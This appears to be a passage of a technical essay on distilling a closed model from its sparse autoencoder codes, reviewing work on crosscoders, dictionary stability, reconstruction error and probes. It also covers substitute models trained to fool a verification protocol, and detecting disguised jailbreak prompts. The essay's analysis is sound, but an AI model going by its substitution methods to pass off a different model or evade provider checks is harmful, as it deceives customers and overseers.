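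The codes changed much more. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions on the same text and selected the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Each code had 100 active latents. On the selected tokens, the two versions shared between about 18 and 67 of these, or 10 to 50% of the latents active in either version.

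Two models can share a dictionary without sharing an ability, and refusal of harmful requests is a clear example. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents whose activity increased most on harmful requests for each of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and only five were on both lists. Adding a direction built from the chat model's list made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, while a direction built from the base model's list did so less than 5% of the time. The dictionary trained on the base model already contained latents for refusal, but the base model didn't use them to refuse. This is encouraging for distillation, because a code can record behaviour that the dictionary's training data didn't include.

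A dictionary trained on a base model doesn't always work well even on fine-tuned versions of that model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports good results for a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics, whose activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's. For a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the dictionary worked much worse. The Gemma model had also gone through an extra round of instruction training.

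Crosscoders are dictionaries that two models share from the start. A crosscoder combines the activations of models A and B into one sparse code, then decodes it separately for each:

z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A and ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

If a latent's decoder vectors for the two models are about equally long, both models use the feature. If one of the vectors is close to zero, only the other model uses it.

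Baek and Tegmark (*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, 2025) trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on three pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a Qwen model, with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters, and a version of it that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. For each latent, they measured the distilled model's share of the combined decoder length. The share was near one half for most latents, so both versions used them. The latents most specific to the distilled models included some for noticing a mistake and some for checking a calculation.

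Setting groups of reasoning latents to zero made the distilled models less likely to produce words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but hardly affected the base models. But Baek and Tegmark zeroed only latents whose decoder vectors were longer in the distilled model, so this choice alone would produce some of the difference.

Their study compares each student before and after distillation but doesn't include R1's own activations, so it can't show whether the new features resemble the teacher's. DeepSeek trained the students on R1's written output, so they developed these features without a feature target. A crosscoder for a teacher and its student would represent both models with a shared set of features, but training one requires raw activations from both, and outsiders don't have those for a closed teacher.

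### Learning a map between models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models from the same family. Each map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained the maps in both directions together, minimising squared error plus a penalty for failing to undo each other.

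A map can stitch two models together by converting the activation from the early layers of one into an input for the later layers of the other. The table gives the next-token loss on OpenWebText, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
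| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues see these losses as evidence that the models share features, while noting that the weaker model limits performance. Every stitched model is worse than the smaller model alone. The last column is the most relevant to distillation because there a small model's later layers receive a larger model's converted intermediate activations. Those layers predict the next word less well from the converted activations than from the small model's own. Training them on the converted activations might have helped, but the map alone didn't transfer any ability.

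Many features kept their meaning when transferred between models. Chen and colleagues used latents from Pythia-70M to classify text from the activations of Pythia-160M. On most of the eight datasets, the original classifiers scored well above chance without retraining, and retrained ones nearly matched classifiers built on the larger model's own dictionary. Directions that make Gemma 2 respond in a particular language also transferred between the 2B and 9B models, though they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

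Whole dictionaries transferred less well. A converted dictionary can detect features only in a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model, so it misses whatever the larger model represents outside that subspace. Still, on Pythia-160M, starting from a converted dictionary instead of from scratch reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30 to 50%.

In all three pairs, the models had the same developer, training data and tokenizer. Mapping between a closed teacher and an open student from different developers would probably be harder. Learning the map would also require the teacher's activations, or at least the decoded approximations available at exposure level 4.

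### Two dictionaries for the same model

If latents were a model's true features, training the dictionary again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same latent in the other dictionary.

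Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its nearest match in the other dictionary activated on short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run will therefore miss some interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

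Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, and it rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries. If these trends continue, a TopK dictionary with millions of latents, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, would vary greatly between runs.

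Martin-Linares and Ling obtained a core of 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000. Their method wasn't designed to count stable features, so the small core doesn't show that hardly any features are stable. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders, in which small groups of latents at the start of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Each cycle selected only from the latents in the smallest reconstruction, and the 197 are those that both of the last two cycles selected.

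Each new cycle also began with the selected latents' encoder vectors already in place and frozen. A latent that survived had continued to be useful, but the new run hadn't discovered it independently, so we can't infer how many latents would reappear with a different seed. The method could still help outsiders. If a provider carried a frozen core from one dictionary to the next, those latents would respond to roughly the same things, and an outsider could continue training on them after an update. The activation values could still shift, because the biases and decoder are new each time.

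### Can an arbitrary dictionary be a good target?

A student needs labels that stay consistent throughout training and depend on something useful in the teacher's activations, but the labels don't have to correspond to the teacher's true features. A dictionary can provide such labels even if another seed would have produced a different dictionary.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Dictionary 1 has latents pointing north, south, east and west, and dictionary 2 has latents pointing north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. With ReLU and no biases, they encode two activations as follows:

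| Activation | Code in dictionary 1 | Code in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | East 1, north 1 | North-east 1.41 |
| (2, 0.5) | East 2, north 0.5 | North-east 1.77, south-east 1.06 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, though they have no latents in common. A student that represented these activations correctly could learn to predict either set of codes, using a separate head for each. No cosine similarity between the two dictionaries exceeds 0.71, so tiny changes in the directions would decide whether any latents counted as shared by Paulo and Belrose's measure.

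The choice of dictionary matters more if the provider shows only which features are active (the support). The two activations have the same support in dictionary 1 (east and north) but different supports in dictionary 2, so a student trained on dictionary 1 would get no signal to tell them apart. Arbitrary choices during dictionary training can therefore determine which distinctions appear in the student's training target, even when both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error.

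CoCoMix gives some evidence that arbitrary labels can work. Its labels came from a TopK dictionary trained on GPT-2's hidden states, and Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with different seeds shared fewer features in GPT-2's residual stream than in its MLPs. Retraining the dictionary with another seed would probably have produced many different labels, yet the students still improved.

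Arbitrary labels may still waste some of the student's capacity. Martin-Linares and Ling describe how a large dictionary can split a general feature for punctuation into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. A student trained on that dictionary would have to learn these distinctions even if the teacher doesn't use them. Researchers could measure the effect by training identical students on codes from several seeds and comparing the results, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

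### How closely can another model match the codes?

Liu provides the most direct measurements of how closely one model can match another's codes. Liu tested whether a substitute model could pass for the advertised one when providers record the 32 strongest latents at every position.

The protocol has three steps:

1. The provider publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record along with its answer. This fixes the record before anyone asks to inspect it.
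2. The customer picks positions at random. The provider reveals the latents recorded there, and the customer checks that they match the fingerprint.
3. The customer scores the revealed latents against a public library of 96 reference prompts.

For each reference prompt, the library lists the 32 latents that should be active, with an expected value μ for each and a typical variation σ caused by differences in hardware and number format. If f is the value in the provider's record, or zero if the latent is missing, the score is:

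z = average of |f − μ| / σ

The customer rejects the provider if the score exceeds the highest score in honest runs. This threshold was 1.51 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.09 for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Qwen's dictionary was a transcoder, which closely resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Making the record added at most 2.1% to running time when the model processed 32 requests together.

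All 17 substitutes that Liu tested exceeded the threshold. Some were unmodified models from other families, and others had been trained to imitate the advertised model's internal states. For each advertised model, the table shows the lowest score after this training.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Score before training | Score after training | Multiple of threshold | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
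| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 57.4 | 4.19 | 2.78 | 1.55 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 205.6 | 105.9 | 97.2 | 436 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 280.2 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 30 times |

These results suggest that exact matching is hard, but the test requires far more precision than distillation does. The score measures errors in units of hardware noise, and honest runs typically drifted by only about 2%. A student could reproduce a latent's value to within 10% and still fail the test, even though an error of that size would hardly matter for training.

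The Qwen result looks better for a distiller. Before training, the substitute scored about 57, as did lists of 32 latents chosen at random, so its record contained almost no usable information about the expected codes. Training reduced the score by 93%. It took 24 minutes on one GPU and cost about 32 cents, which is tiny compared with a real distillation run. But the score covers only the 96 reference prompts, which the substitute had access to during training, so the match might be worse on other text.

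The other runs don't show how close a match could get. All the trained substitutes used small sets of added weights, and the longest run lasted 3,000 steps. Doubling the size of these sets made the Qwen score worse (6.42). Runs that included ordinary language training also ended with higher perplexity than the best-scoring run, which had none. Both results suggest the training was poorly tuned. Liu states that the protocol has not been shown to detect a fully retrained model, and the largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

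The perplexities matter more for whether abilities carry over. The substitutes became worse at predicting text even as their internal states became more like those of the advertised model, and the Gemma substitutes were practically unusable. Imitating a model's internal states evidently doesn't give a student that model's abilities if nothing else in training preserves or improves its language skills. CoCoMix students, which also trained on next-token prediction, improved even though they didn't have to match GPT-2's codes to within hardware noise, so a student can learn from a target without reproducing it accurately.

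### Mapping raw activations

Raw activations are harder to compare across models than sparse codes because their values have no meaning outside the teacher's own space. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difficulty depends on the relationship between the models. In its method, On-Policy Representation Distillation, the student writes solutions to mathematics problems, and the teacher and student both process the text. The loss is the squared difference between their hidden states across all layers and the last 2,000 tokens of each solution.

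In the first experiment, the teacher was a version of the student with further reinforcement learning, so their hidden states started out very similar. The method could compare them directly, without a map. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. These models differ in depth and width, so Yang and colleagues built what they call a bridge:

1. At each layer, they find the r directions along which the teacher's hidden states vary most.
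2. They train a linear map from the student's hidden state to those r numbers, with both models frozen.
3. They freeze the map and train the student to match the teacher's r numbers.

The teacher in the third experiment was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which also has a different tokenizer. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The baselines train the student on the teacher's output probabilities, either for the one token the student wrote or for the student's 16 most likely tokens.

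| | Same origin (%) | Different size (%) | Different tokenizer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 55.3 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Student before distillation | 39.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Output probabilities, one token | 50.9 | 15.3 | Training collapsed |
| Output probabilities, 16 tokens | 52.5 | 10.4 | Not reported |
| Hidden states | 54.5 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

Hidden-state distillation closed about 95% of the gap between student and teacher when the models had the same origin, 25% when they differed in size, and 5% when they also had different tokenizers. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the teachers and starting gaps differed, but the drop is large. A closed frontier teacher and an open student would be most like the pair with different sizes and tokenizers.

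For the models of different sizes, the simplest output-based method did better than training on hidden states. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because their hidden-state loss doesn't train the student's output layer. Further training on output probabilities raised the hidden-state student's accuracy from 11.2% to 13.6%, still below the 15.3% from training on output probabilities alone.

Yang and colleagues also report how often at least one of the 16 attempts was correct. The one-token baseline and the hidden-state method tied at 30.8% on this measure, which they take as a sign of equal underlying capability. The measure also shows larger gains in the tokenizer experiment, rising from 4.5% to 21.3%. But the 4.5% can't be right, because on one set of problems they list the original student as solving 3.5% in its best attempts and 7.5% on average, and the best of 16 attempts can't be worse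 than the average.

The bridge worked with very few dimensions. For the two Qwen models, the mapped hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 95% with eight dimensions (r = 8), 88% with 256 and 77% with 2,048. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models share a few important directions and that the rest is mostly noise for distillation. The remaining directions may instead contain useful information that a linear map can't predict from the student. Eight dimensions can't separately represent the strengths of around 100 active latents, and many rare features probably lie outside the directions that vary most.

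This target is also about as compact as a sparse code. Eight numbers for each of the student's 28 layers take 448 bytes per token at 16 bits each, compared with 393 to 470 bytes for Gemma 2 9B's sparse code at one layer. A provider that released only the leading directions would give outsiders a dense target of similar size.

Yang and colleagues also found that training the map and the student together worked worse than freezing the map before training the student, because the target shifts during joint training. CoCoMix trained its prediction head together with the student, so fitting the head in advance might improve sparse targets too. A frozen map to a few leading directions would also be a stronger raw baseline for CoCoMix than GPT-2's full hidden state. Comparing against it would help show whether sparse codes have an advantage beyond filtering out what the student can't match.

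## What does the dictionary miss, and does that limit the student?

A dictionary discards part of every raw activation. If that part is mostly noise, as Tack and colleagues conjecture, a student may be better off without it. If it includes information that the teacher uses, the codes leave out part of how the teacher reached its prediction. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much of the activation is lost but not whether the teacher uses the lost part.

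### Size of the error and cost of the error

The usual measure of size is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as follows:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens. The variance explained is 1 − FVU. Researchers also run the model with ĥ in place of h and record how much its next-token loss rises, which the same paper calls the splice cost.

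A dictionary with a small FVU can still raise the teacher's loss a lot when its reconstruction replaces h. Suppose a teacher is about to produce an article in French or Portuguese, and h consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for French and −2 for Portuguese. The second is 0.3 if the noun that follows is feminine and −0.3 if it is masculine. All four combinations are equally common, and with both numbers the teacher gives the right article ("le", "la", "o" or "a") a probability of 90%.

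If a dictionary reproduces the language exactly but omits the gender, its squared error is 0.09 and its FVU is 0.09/4.09, or 2.2%. The model can then only choose between the two articles at random, so its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69. If a dictionary instead captures the gender but shrinks the language number from 2 to 1.7, the FVU is the same. The language is still clear from the smaller number, so the loss hardly changes.

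Real dictionaries show the same mismatch between reconstruction error and loss. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention head outputs and the MLP outputs in each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was roughly comparable across the three, but the loss rose consistently more for the residual stream than for the other two.

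The FVU also depends on which tokens count towards it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders from the developers of the Qwen models, excluded activations of extreme length from training. These occurred mostly in two of the smaller models, often at the first token of a text. Suppose 999 ordinary tokens each have a variance of 1 and an error of 0.2, and one extreme token has a variance of 10,000 and no error. The FVU is 1.8% overall but 20% on the ordinary tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) left out the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

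Many papers convert the splice cost into a percentage of loss recovered. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formula:

recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score well. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the score is 98%. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses a different formula, 2 − H*/H_orig, which would give the same reconstruction 90%. The post warns against comparing such scores across papers without converting them.

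### From GPT-4 to the open models of 2026

OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on the usual formula. Gao and colleagues considered that figure misleading and preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

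That figure probably overstates how much information was missing. GPT-4's later layers had never processed reconstructions during training, so some of the extra loss may come from unfamiliar inputs. Layers trained on reconstructions might do better with the same codes. The figure also doesn't predict how well a student would perform, because a student would not have to run on reconstructions.

Public dictionaries now cover much larger open models than they did in 2024. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters.

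Fewer reconstruction figures than dictionaries are available for models of this size. McDougall and colleagues plot fidelity as curves, and the description of training in *Qwen-Scope* gives the sizes and sparsity of its dictionaries but not their reconstruction errors. The clearest recent figures are for small models. The model card *REINS SAE* reports an average normalised error of 10.98% for Qwen3.5-4B and 9.52% for Qwen3.5-2B, with about 128 active latents per token.

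These errors can't be extrapolated to a frontier model. Gao and colleagues found that, with k fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error. They also fitted a formula that predicts a GPT-4 autoencoder's error from its number of latents and k. For 16 million latents and k = 128, the formula gives an FVU of about 23%.

### Missing, split and absorbed features

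Some features are missing because they are rare. Engels and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues looked at groups of features such as chemical elements, cities and foods, and found that a feature's frequency predicts whether a dictionary learns it. This is because leaving out a rare feature barely raises the reconstruction loss. If a feature accounts for 10% of the variance on one token in a million, omitting it adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the FVU. The codes might therefore barely describe a specialised skill that a distiller cares about, such as an unusual branch of chemistry, even if the average error is low.

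Wider dictionaries recover some rare features, but they also use latents to split features that narrower dictionaries already captured, as in the earlier punctuation example. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much dictionaries miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

Absorption is harder to detect because it doesn't increase the reconstruction error at all. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe how a general latent such as "math" can stay inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active, because the sparsity penalty rewards using fewer latents. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for mathematics in general and (0, 1) is what distinguishes algebra, so that a token about algebra has h = (1, 1). A dictionary could represent it in two ways:

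| | "Math" latent | "Algebra" latent | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, along (1, 0) | 1, along (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Math absorbed | 0 | 1.41, along (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |

Training favors the version with absorption because it is sparser. This doesn't affect a student trained on decoded activations, since ĥ is the same in both versions. But a student trained on the support has to learn that the "math" feature means mathematics other than algebra. The support still shows when a text is about mathematics, because "algebra" implies it, but "mathematics other than algebra" is an artificial category that the student might not otherwise form.

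Training the dictionary on more data doesn't necessarily help. In one series in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recovered loss was 96.1% at both 25 million and 500 million training tokens, so it didn't reflect the rise in the absorbed fraction from 13.8% to 21.8%. The average number of active latents also fell from 331 to 268, which may account for some of the absorption.

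Latents can also fail to activate for no obvious reason. Tian and colleagues measured this by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asking for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 that scored highly on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

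Poorly written passages don't seem to be the reason latents fail to activate. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider, across seven types of autoencoder. The test excluded latents that were too rare or depended on long contexts. This removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent Gemma dictionaries, so the true trend could be stronger or weaker.

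For a student, low sensitivity acts like label noise. Two passages about watermelons may have different codes even though people see no relevant difference between them. If the student doesn't learn whatever obscure distinction the encoder is making, it will have some error, and a squared-error loss would push its predictions towards an average of the codes.

### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

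Some of the dictionary's error may not come from missing features, which a wide enough dictionary would capture. Gao and colleagues fitted their results better by allowing for some error that no number of latents would remove. By their formula for GPT-4, this error floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. With 16 million latents, 128 of them active, the floor would account for about three-quarters of the total error. They suggest that it could reflect another kind of structure or unstructured noise in the activations.

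Engels and colleagues call the unexplained part of activations "dark matter". They studied it in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a linear map from h to the reconstruction error:

h − ĥ = B h + n

B h is the linear error, which the map can predict, and n is the nonlinear error that remains. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The linear error shrank as dictionaries widened at a fixed L0, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models.

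They think the linear error contains features that a wider dictionary would eventually learn, while the nonlinear error mostly doesn't. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

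Engels and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of dictionary directions. Total error fell by only 3 to 5%, and nonlinear error hardly changed. Features that aren't single directions may explain some of the remaining error. Engels and others had earlier found that language models arrange some concepts in circles. If a model placed the days of the week around a circle, two numbers would describe any position, but a dictionary that could activate only one latent at a time would need a separate latent for each day.

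A small dictionary's error on a token also predicted a larger dictionary's error on that token well. If a provider switched to a larger dictionary, the student's targets would improve on average, but the worst ones would still occur in much the same contexts.

The part of an activation that the dictionary misses affects the model's predictions, so it isn't just noise. Engels and colleagues added each kind of error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Adding back either kind recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest. They also describe a dispute about whether these errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing an activation h with its reconstruction ĥ raised the loss more than random errors of the same size did. Two later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random errors pointed from one real activation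 towards another. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes to an activation.

An outsider can't correct even the linear error, because computing B h requires the raw activation h. The provider could supply the correction. Engels and colleagues also suggest that future autoencoders might include a small dense channel alongside the sparse one. For a closed model, this would make the target more complete but also reveal more of h.

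### Latents that describe the training text

Some latents may exist because of the text used to train the autoencoder rather than because the teacher relies on them. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives the example of a language model that never saw Wikipedia in training. An autoencoder trained on its activations for Wikipedia articles would probably develop a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because this helps compress the activations. Nothing in the model's own training would have favored a separate direction for that style. The post argues this without reporting an experiment.

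A randomly initialized model has learned nothing that a latent could describe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues whose title includes the claim that sparse autoencoders "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". If a dictionary finds interpretable latents in such a model, interpretability is weak evidence that a latent reflects what the teacher learned.

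Training a dictionary on one kind of text can also make it worse on other kinds. The model card *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes autoencoders that an individual developer trained on programming text for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. They are meant for selecting features to train a draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check. This is close to distillation, although the teacher is open.

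On the model's reasoning text, the dictionary's reconstructions reduced "recon-τ" by 8.5% after 50 million training tokens and by 16% after a further 60 million tokens of code. Here τ is probably the number of draft tokens the large model accepts at a time. If so, further training on code made the dictionary less useful for reasoning text.

Latents that reflect only the text can still help a student, much as ConceptLM improved without a teacher. But they contain no information about the teacher, and someone training the student can't easily identify them.

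### Probes on codes and probes on raw activations

Researchers can test whether the missing part matters for a task by training two probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input), one on the sparse code and one on h. If the probe on h is consistently better, the code has lost useful information or made it harder to extract.

How well latents appear to capture concepts depends on the baseline. In 2024, Gao and colleagues took 61 tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and for each one chose the single latent whose pre-activation best predicted the answer. These latents did substantially better than individual dimensions of the residual stream, but that is a weak baseline because a concept rarely aligns with a single dimension. A linear probe on all d dimensions is a much stronger baseline.

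In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on latents with stronger baselines. They chose difficult conditions where interpretable latents might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve results.

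Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. Linear probes on raw activations worked very well, and probes on sparse autoencoder latents did worse. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team concluded that it should give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

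In one reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. If people already know which concept they want and have labelled examples, a direct probe should be hard to beat. Autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Researchers at Google also kept building the tools. McDougall and colleagues released *Gemma Scope 2* later that year, though they were less excited about designing new types of autoencoder. They list comparisons with simple baselines as an open problem.

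The reply is somewhat persuasive for distillation, since a distiller wants the teacher's whole behaviour and has no list of concepts to probe for. But lost information is still a problem. DeepMind's result suggests that a standard dictionary can weaken the signal for something as important as harmful intent. Gallifant and colleagues found the opposite on similar tasks, where their classifiers did better with sparse features than with hidden states. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the dictionary, the task and how researchers train the probes.

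### Sparse concepts trained to predict text

A sparse code can also come from an encoder trained for something other than reconstructing h. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce (2025) trained an encoder to produce the sparse concepts that best help another model predict text. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the model to interpret.

The method divides each passage into three parts of 16 tokens and trains as follows:

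1. Llama reads the first two parts. A linear encoder converts its layer-15 activations for the middle part into sparse codes, with 16 of 32,768 concepts active per token.
2. A second linear map turns each code back into a vector and passes it to the decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights. The decoder doesn't see the first two parts of the text.
3. The decoder predicts the third part, and training adjusts the encoder, the second map and the decoder's added weights to reduce its loss.

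Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's predicted probabilities instead of the real text. The results were similar but slightly worse.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as employment or marital status. They tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of this training. After 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder did about as well as a similar model with access to the entire residual stream. The same decoder did poorly with codes from a frozen conventional autoencoder.

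This is the most direct evidence that a dictionary's training objective affects how much another model can do with its codes. Both encoders were sparse and read the same layer, but the one trained for prediction was much more useful. But Huang and colleagues trained all their encoders on at most 144 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion to train their GPT-4 autoencoder. A conventional autoencoder with that much training might have done better.

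Even the predictive codes lost information that mattered for harder tasks. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could recognise that a disguised prompt was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. On the most complicated of three disguises, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it bypassed the bottleneck and received raw activations, although it had never been trained on such input. On another disguise, which framed the request as part of a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%.

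With more than 36 million tokens, conventional autoencoders with 50 active latents had more interpretable latents than the predictive encoder. They were also better at finding latents related to a concept that the researchers had artificially added to Llama's activations. Describing h faithfully and being useful to another model appear to be separate goals, and a provider that wanted to protect its model might choose a dictionary that is good only at describing h.

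The decoder is also very unlike a typical student because it starts with Llama's own weights. It already has Llama's abilities and only needs to learn to read the concepts. A small student from another developer would have to learn much more.

### Is the code a ceiling on what the student can learn?

These gaps might seem to limit the student to what the codes contain. The argument resembles the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, under which no calculation on z can recover information about h that z has lost. By this argument, if a dictionary omits 20% of the variance, the student could not learn that part.

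The inequality applies to a model that receives only z. The decoder in *Predictive Concept Decoders* is roughly in that position because it has to judge a prompt it can't read, and the bottleneck did limit some results. A student being distilled receives the same text from which the teacher computed h, so it has all the information the teacher had, apart from any hidden system message. It also trains on next-token prediction, which rewards it for learning whatever helps predict the text, including anything the dictionary leaves out.

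In CoCoMix, the students got only four labels per token from a weak teacher, but they still learned grammar, facts and everything else they needed from the text. The labels supplemented that training and didn't limit what the students could learn.

What remains of the ceiling argument is a limit on the loss. The code loss can't distinguish between two students that produce the same code, even if they differ in the part of h that the dictionary misses. In the example with French and Portuguese articles, suppose the provider's dictionary captures the language and omits the gender. The teacher's activation before "la" is (2, 0.3), and its decoded code is (2, 0). Four students with different states before that word would compare as follows:

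| Student | State before "la" | Error against the decoded code | Error against the raw activation | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | (2, 0.3) | 0 on the language number | 0 | 0.11 |
| No gender | (2, 0) | 0 on the language number | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Reversed gender | (2, −0.3) | 0 on the language number | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| Correct gender, wrong use | (2, 0.3) | 0 on the language number | 0 | 2.30 |

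The third column compares only the language number because the trainer's linear map can discard the rest of the student's state. All four students do equally well on the code loss. A raw target would give a lower loss to the students with the correct gender, but it can't distinguish the one that then chooses "la" from the one that chooses "le". The next-token loss distinguishes all the students that behave differently.

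A student with spare dimensions doesn't have to discard gender, even when it is trained on the decoded code, because the map can extract the language from one direction while the student keeps gender in another. The target doesn't help the student learn gender, so the student has to learn it from the text at the same rate as it would without a teacher.

How well the training text supplies what the dictionary misses depends on the text's source. If the teacher generated the text, the choice of "le" or "la" shows which gender the teacher assigns to a French noun, and with enough examples the student will learn to make the same choices. Web text reflects human usage instead, so if the teacher consistently gets a noun's gender wrong, a student trained on web text will learn the correct gender. This improves the student as a model but makes it a less accurate copy of the teacher.

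Gaps in the dictionary matter most for behaviour that the training text doesn't show. Web pages, for example, don't show which requests a particular assistant would refuse. If the dictionary has no good latent for harmful intent, or the provider has removed it, codes computed on those pages won't show this either. The student would need examples of the teacher's answers to such requests, which is ordinary distillation from outputs.

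### What happens after the coded layer

The fourth student in the table has the right activation but still predicts the wrong word because its later layers use the activation differently. A code for one layer describes the teacher's calculation at that point and leaves the rest of the calculation unspecified. Codes from OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary would leave the last sixth of the layers undescribed, and codes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries would leave out about half.

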